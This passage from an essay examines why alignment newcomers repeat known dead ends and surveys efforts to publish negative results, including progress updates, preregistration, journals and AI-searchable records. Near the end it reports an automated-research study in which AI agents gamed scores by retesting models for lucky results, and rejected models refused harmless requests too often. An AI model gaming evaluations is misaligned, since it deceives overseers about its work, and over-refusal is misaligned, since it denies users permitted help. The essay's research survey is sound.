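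Other entrants repeated failures already on the list. Some proposed rewarding a reporter for answers that were hard to predict. ARC had already described how a reporter could satisfy such a rule by choosing at random among the situations that fit the video, so the best of these proposals received only honourable mentions. In the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, another contestant posted two rough ideas that ARC thought its existing counterexamples covered, and asked why the ideas did not qualify. This person had quoted a page of ARC's report but did not see why the counterexamples applied.

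Repeating a dead end also took little effort in this contest, because a proposal needed no experiments and a counterexample could defeat it within a short discussion. ARC was looking for strategies that would work even in the worst case, so a defeated strategy might still be useful on real models. The ELK report said that even some of the simplest approaches had not been thoroughly explored.

### Wentworth's list of common first ideas

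A few months after the contest, *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (johnswentworth, 2022) described similar repetition among newcomers in general. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, wrote it just after spending a summer training about a dozen people at MATS. He was answering people who wanted to fund nearly everyone willing to try alignment research, on the theory that many independent bets would include a few winners, and he thought the bets were not independent.

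Wentworth guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first propose training one AI to help align another. The first AI might interpret the second, criticise its plans or design a safer system. Newcomers who know less about the standard arguments suggest training on human feedback, or fixing problems as they appear. Those with a taste for theory tend to reinvent versions of CIRL, the assistance game described earlier, as Wentworth himself did when he started.

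He also guessed that most people need about five years to get from their first bad idea to something plausibly useful, and that his training had saved the typical participant about three years. He called these numbers highly subjective and tentative. He was judging his own teaching without a comparison group, and judging people's ideas by his own standards.

Evan Hubinger, who had proposed market making, disputed the word "bad" for the ideas on AI assistance. He considered them reasonable directions, but thought newcomers were mistaking whole research topics for solutions. If he is right, a newcomer who proposes AI assistance has found a popular field but has not yet reached any particular dead end.

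If Wentworth's impressions are right, a missing record is probably not the main cause of the repetition. Newcomers reinvented CIRL even though theorists had published papers on it. He linked some of the common ideas to people who were less aware of the standard arguments, which implies that those arguments were already available. He recommended practicing finding faults in one's own plans, preferably in a group of peers. A longer list of failures would help people who searched it before starting, but those who think an idea is new may not search.

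### The missing case

The most direct evidence that newcomers repeat dead ends would be a case where a researcher finished a failed project and then discovered that someone else had already failed the same way. Public examples are hard to find in alignment research.

The claim that newcomers repeat dead ends is common. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a forum post, argues that because of MIRI's secrecy, nobody knows what the institute tried in some areas or why it failed, so other people either make the same mistakes or trust MIRI's judgement blindly. This is plausible given what MIRI withheld. But the passage names no group that repeated one of MIRI's failures, and the secrecy would make it hard for anyone outside MIRI to recognise a repetition.

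More generally, a second team that repeats an unpublished failure may well leave its own failure unpublished too. Even if it publishes, it will learn about the first attempt only if someone involved in that attempt reads the write-up and speaks up. Repetitions of published failures are much easier to notice, so the ELK contest and Wentworth's list probably make them look more common than they are, relative to repetitions of unpublished ones.

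Newcomers sometimes publish their failures. In *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, BorisTheBrave (2025) wrote up several projects from a sabbatical spent learning AI safety. He included only those that "still have something to say", so even this unusually open account leaves out some failures. He told a commenter that he hadn't expected anyone to read the projects in such depth. The commenter then pointed out that the code for one project was in a private repository, so a later researcher could read that the project had failed but could not easily check whether a mistake in the code was to blame.

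There is better evidence from other sciences that people act on failures they hear about. In the Springer Nature survey, some respondents said they had cancelled planned research because of such failures. They were recalling their own behaviour, and the survey did not show that the cancelled projects would have failed. Still, records of failures must prevent some repetition, even if newcomers ignore some of them.

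### When a repeat is worth making

Even a newcomer who knows about an earlier failure may have good reason to try again. Suppose, as before, that an idea has a 30% chance of being sound, but that a team trying a sound idea now succeeds only half the time, because experiments go wrong and people make poor choices. After one recorded failure, the chance that the idea is sound falls to about 18% (0.15/0.85). A second four-month attempt then has about a 9% chance of success, so it is worthwhile if success would be worth more than about 45 person-months, compared with about 27 for the first attempt.

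A good write-up can make a repeat less worthwhile by showing that the first team tested the idea properly. It can also make another attempt more worthwhile by showing exactly what went wrong, so that the next team knows what to change, as later theorists did with debate.

Many of the ideas that newcomers repeat are considered failures because of arguments rather than experiments, and people disagree about how much weight such arguments deserve. In the comments on *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*, one reader worried that researchers drop ideas because they aren't guaranteed to work, and may end up with a collection of undeveloped ideas that each had one possible flaw. Another commenter, Quintin Pope, thought it nearly impossible to reason correctly about such questions without experiments. For example, he said nobody had given a clear, mechanistic reason why rewarding an AI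 agent for making people smile was bound to fail, although he agreed it was probably a terrible idea.

Wentworth answered that a strategy which breaks at the first surprise will fail in practice, because a new field always has surprises. He thought newcomers often argue that the particular failure in a counterexample is unlikely, and overlook the wider class of failures it represents. He also thought people had plenty of evidence from similar situations in ordinary life, even without a formal experiment. In his view, most people should leave an idea alone if it looks unlikely to work, though one or two might pursue it so that the field doesn't rely on a single approach.

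This seems like the right way to divide effort, but it assumes the accepted objection is sound. Radford Neal, a statistician, pointed out that the field may need someone who can see that the usual reason for rejecting an idea is mistaken. A beginner who hears that reason from a respected mentor is less likely to spot the flaw than one who reads it in a paper and keeps trying. Wentworth replied that he gave his trainees little direct feedback for this reason, and wanted them to look for the flaws themselves. But his programme did include exercises in imagining what he or Eliezer Yudkowsky would object to. Jan Kulveit suspected that alignment research had been harmed by too many people learning to think in a crude version of Yudkowsky's terms.

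Repeating an old attempt can also be good training. ARC presented its ELK contest partly as a way for people to learn how its researchers think. The post *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* argued that it is much easier to make one move and answer one objection than to take on an overwhelming open problem. People learn by inventing a strategy and finding out why it fails, largely even if others have already done the same. But this argument works best when an attempt takes an afternoon. It is weaker when someone takes four months to rediscover a known flaw, particularly if they are on a short fellowship.

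The reasons an idea failed can also become outdated. Using AI to help align AI, the idea Wentworth heard most often in 2022, depends heavily on how capable the AI is. In 2026 Anthropic was testing whether AI agents could work as researchers and train other models to be less deceptive, less inclined to flatter users and harder to jailbreak. It chose these problems partly because they have public benchmarks, and contrasted them with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge. A conclusion from 2022 that AI systems were too weak to help would be a poor reason to avoid this work now, but an objection that people could not check the AI's help would still apply to the problems Anthropic left out.

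## Attempts to put failures on the record

Newcomers can learn from someone else's failure only if a researcher writes it up, a venue accepts it, and the newcomers find it. People in alignment and machine learning have tried to make each step easier.

### Laboratory progress updates

In 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a batch of short write-ups that did not yet meet its standard for a paper. They included replications, negative results and early steps in larger projects. The team took the idea from monthly updates by Anthropic's interpretability team. It asked readers to treat each item like something a colleague might mention at a lab meeting. It expected to be wrong about some of them, so it tried to state how confident it was and why.

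One item tested ghost grads, a method from Anthropic's January update for reviving "dead" features, which are features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that never become active. The method adds a term to the training loss, whereas the usual remedy was to reset dead features during training. DeepMind's team found that ghost grads worked less well than resetting. Multiplying the added term by the share of dead features made the method competitive, but the team saw no compelling reason to switch. It also tried several suggestions from Anthropic's February update and adopted one.

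Two other items concerned the search for an easier test bed. The team wanted to train SAEs on small models it already understood, so that it could check whether the SAEs found the right features. It tried compressing networks made with Tracr, a tool that turns a written program into a neural network, and came to think this might be very difficult without changing the program. It also tried a well-known toy model, but it was too simple to stand in for a language model. Both projects look like sensible ways for a newcomer to start, so these reports could save someone a few weeks of work.

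DeepMind's March 2025 post on detecting harmful prompts was a later collection of the same kind. It is unclear whether the team has published another since.

Anthropic's series continued into 2026, though less often. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated copy of the team's news feed, lists eight updates for 2024, seven for 2025 and two for 2026 by late July. Six months passed between the November 2025 *Circuits Updates* (Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) and the next one (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026), though the team released several longer papers in that time.

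The updates have also become narrower. The July 2024 update covered five topics, while the last three cover one each. In the June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) described SAEs trained on activations averaged over a whole conversation turn. An ordinary SAE produces a separate set of active features for every token, which is far too much to read in a long conversation. A judge model preferred the averaged features as a description of a turn 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time with the averaged features, compared with 95% with ordinary ones.

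The researchers reported the weaker score, but they also had a full paper on the method, so the result would probably have become public anyway. Anthropic still tells readers that some items in the series are minor points that will probably never become papers, but updates that cover only one topic have less room for them.

### Registering experiments in advance

With progress updates, researchers choose which failures to share after they have seen the results. In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Aaron Scher proposed that researchers file the plan for an experiment before running it. Ideally, a venue that deliberately accepts negative and neutral results would promise at that stage to publish whatever the experiment found, much like the Registered Reports that some psychology journals offer. The database would also list projects that people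 had started, which a study of unpublished alignment failures would need.

Scher saw many drawbacks to the database. A badly run experiment that fails teaches readers almost nothing, so the database would need reviewers, and the people best able to review might have more important work to do. The database would also miss private work, and would be useful only if many researchers took part. Writing up every failure might not be worth the effort, especially for a venue that few people respected.

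Putting failures on the record could make research more varied if researchers stop trying the same bad idea first, or less varied if they cluster around whatever they see others doing.

Scher concluded that the database did not seem a very good idea, given its costs and the chance of failure, and suggested two cheaper options. Well-known researchers could publicly encourage people to publish negative results, and funders could offer small grants for writing them up. The grants would address a problem seen in the TESS studies, where many null results were never written up.

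It is unclear whether anyone has tried to build the database. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, hosted preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021. In *Reproducibility*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) describe these and similar efforts as small, with few submissions compared with the main conferences. They note that AI venues still don't require preregistration, and they want it to be mandatory. They also cite a survey in which researchers recommended preregistration overall, although it could make projects longer and more stressful.

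### Journals and workshops

The founders of the Alignment Journal want it to publish careful work that doesn't suit a machine-learning conference. They plan to pay reviewers and credit them by name. Reviewers will write a second abstract for each accepted paper, explaining who should read the paper, what it contributes and what its weaknesses are. The founders also want software to handle routine work, such as finding suitable reviewers and flagging errors that are easy to check. They hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission.

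A reviewers' abstract could be especially useful for a negative result, because the reviewers could say whether the team had tested the idea fairly. That would partly address Scher's concern about badly run experiments.

The journal suits some failures better than others. It will at first focus on theory and concepts, such as formal safety proofs and the theory of agents, and on experiments relevant to them. It does not plan to publish replications of experiments initially. When a reader asked about accepting papers based on their experimental plans, a member of the team gave the idea low priority because publication bias is probably less of a problem for conceptual work than for psychology.

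That seems right for a finished proof, which readers can check. But a theorist who spends a year failing to prove something may leave no record, like a psychologist with a null result. The team member did ask to hear from anyone who thought alignment had a serious publication bias problem.

The journal expected to open for submissions in April 2026 at the earliest. It is unclear whether it has published a negative result yet.

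Workshops at machine-learning conferences have been asking for negative results for longer. The series "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which began in 2020, invites papers on ideas that looked promising but did not work in practice. Another NeurIPS workshop, Science for Deep Learning, ran a "debunking challenge" for papers that test common beliefs in the field. Reviewers for such workshops won't reject a paper simply because its result is negative. A debunking challenge, however, does little to encourage researchers to report that their own new method has failed.

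### Language models as readers

Lee argues that it used to make sense for researchers to publish only what had worked, because finding a record of a failed attempt could take more effort than trying the idea again. Language models can search and compare far more text than a person can, so Lee thinks this reasoning no longer holds.

Suppose a project would take four months, or about 670 working hours, and a thorough search has a 5% chance of turning up a failure that makes the project pointless. The search is then worth up to about 34 hours, and a person might well need that long to go through the relevant papers and forum posts. If an AI assistant cuts the search to ten minutes of the researcher's time, the search is worth doing even if that chance is only one in 4,000.

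The assistant can find only what somebody has written down. Lee hopes that easier searching will give people more reason to publish, and adds that failures would make good training data. Lee cites a chemistry study in which a language model predicted reactions better after researchers included failed reactions in its training. Chemists can describe a failed reaction in a standard form, but doing the same for a failed alignment idea is much harder.

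Lee's paper, which contains no experiments, proposes giving language models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and asking them to predict which succeeded. This would show whether the models were too optimistic and whether reading about related failures improved their predictions.

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, makes a related argument about AI systems that carry out research themselves. They learn from a literature that leaves out most failures, so they may confidently propose ideas that people have already tried and rejected. Chauhan measures the problem with a "null result gap":

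Δ = share of claims presented as successful − share of claims that are true or replicate

Both shares refer to published claims. For psychology, Chauhan uses rough figures of 92% and 36%, which give a gap of 0.56. Chauhan then argues that an AI system will make the distortion worse when it finds papers, summarises them and judges new ideas, by factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 respectively, which multiply to about 2.18. Chauhan chose these factors with other studies in mind, but acknowledges that they were not measured on a working AI research system.

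The gap is also a poor measure of missing failures. A field that published only true successes and hid every failure would have a gap of zero, because all its published claims would hold up. A field that published everything but ran careless experiments could have a large gap.

Some measurements Chauhan cites are more worrying than the model. In one study, researchers asked a small OpenAI model, ChatGPT-4o-mini, to assess 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other concerns. It wrote 6,510 reports, and none mentioned the retractions or concerns. Newer systems that check the web may do better, but the study shows that a language model can miss a failure even when it is on the public record.

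Chauhan wants databases of null results that AI systems can search, though this remains a proposal. Each record would give the hypothesis, the protocol, the result with its uncertainty, and a link to any preregistered plan.

### AI agents that record their own attempts

The Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) used a system much like the one Scher had imagined, but for AI agents. Five agents worked in parallel on each of ten problems, such as deception and flattery, looking for ways to train the behaviour out of small open models.

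Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, reasons and data. The system then froze the text so the agent could not revise it after seeing the result. Another AI model checked that the paper matched the agent's code. After scoring, the paper was posted unchanged, whatever the result, on a forum that the other agents could read.

The agents proposed 1,601 methods in the main experiments. Most were not winners, and the published study describes the failures mainly in groups. The percentages in the first two rows below are shares of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score.

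| What the agents tried | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Improving resistance to hidden instructions on a single benchmark | The best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others |
| Reducing flattery only by training on example answers | The best methods closed 4.5% or 6.0% of the gap, against 26.4% without this restriction |
| Improving a larger model on ten problems at once | 69 of the 73 rejected versions refused harmless requests too often |
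| Testing the same model again in the hope of a lucky score | The researchers counted this as cheating, and it made up 26 of 39 confirmed cases |

These results would help someone planning similar work. But the study includes only a few of the short papers, so a reader cannot look up a particular method there to learn why it failed.

The researchers also tested whether the forum helped the agents. On the flattery problem, agents with the forum closed 23.3% of the gap after 150 methods, compared with 17.1% for agents that could not see one another's results. This is about as close as anyone has come to testing whether a shared record speeds up alignment research. But each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs under the same conditions differed by more than these two did. The forum also contained successes, so even a clear difference would not show how much the failures had helped.

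The results show some signs of the clustering that worried Scher. On the flattery problem, 98% of the methods relied on the same basic technique, following an influential paper. In another experiment, the researchers gave five agents five different ideas from human experts, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. The forum may have made the agents' ideas more alike, but the agents had also read the same literature and ran on the same model, so their ideas might have been similar without it.

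### Objections to publishing failures

Scher's concern about badly run experiments applies to all of these schemes. Suppose that 30% of ideas are sound, and that a skilled team gets a sound idea to work 80% of the time, while an unskilled team does so 20% of the time. The chance that an idea is sound drops to about 8% after a skilled team fails, but only to about 26% after an unskilled team fails. A reader who can't tell which kind of team wrote the report may abandon an idea that deserves another try.

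Lee proposes labeling each failure as a faulty method (such as too small a sample), a negative result from a sound experiment, or unclear. Lee thinks a negative result from a sound experiment is almost always worth publishing, but a faulty method is worth publishing only if the mistake is common. The labels would help, although researchers may be poor judges of their own work and might prefer to blame the idea rather than their method. Independent reviewers could correct some of this. Lee also warns that a large number of careless reports could be worse than the current silence, and AI tools would make that outcome more likely by making reports easier to write.

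Another objection is that few people read records of failure. AI search should help, and so should clearer labelling by authors. Scher's post begins with a list of search terms, including "null results" and "publication bias", so that anyone with the same idea could find it. A researcher whose method has failed could likewise list the method's various names. This takes almost no effort and would also help people who search without an AI assistant.

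Writing up a failure also takes time away from new research. A rough note that takes three days is worth writing if it has at least a one in 28 chance of saving somebody else a four-month project. That is a good use of time for the field, but the author does the work and someone else gets the benefit. Scher's grants would pay authors for this work, while informal updates take less time because they need less polish. An AI assistant could also draft a report from the code and logs, but the author would still have to check it, since a confident but wrong explanation of a failure could mislead readers more than having no report.

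The broadest objection is that people should not publish AI research at all. Some people on LessWrong argue that almost any insight into AI will help the many people building powerful systems more than the few trying to make those systems safe. They think researchers should share ideas privately with people they trust, or keep them to themselves.

Critics reply that it is hard to come up with an idea that would substantially speed up AI development, and that developers ignore most ideas that lack strong evidence. They also think that alignment researchers do worse work when they are afraid to discuss it. One critic added that knowing which ideas are correct is the valuable part. This point is less reassuring about negative results, because developers can use a record of failures to decide which ideas to skip. How much that matters depends on the method. Developers would gain little from knowing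 that a detector for harmful prompts had failed, but they might gain more from a detailed account of failed attempts to find a better training algorithm.

A public register of experiments has risks. If researchers left dangerous projects out of an otherwise complete list, the gaps might show a novice where to look. Scher objected that the same argument would count against any clear overview of the field. A harder problem arises if a registered experiment produces a dangerous result. Publishing the result would be harmful, but withholding it might reveal that the experiment had found something. Letting people withdraw plans without giving a reason would help only if many also withdrew for ordinary reasons, such as a new job or a lack of time.
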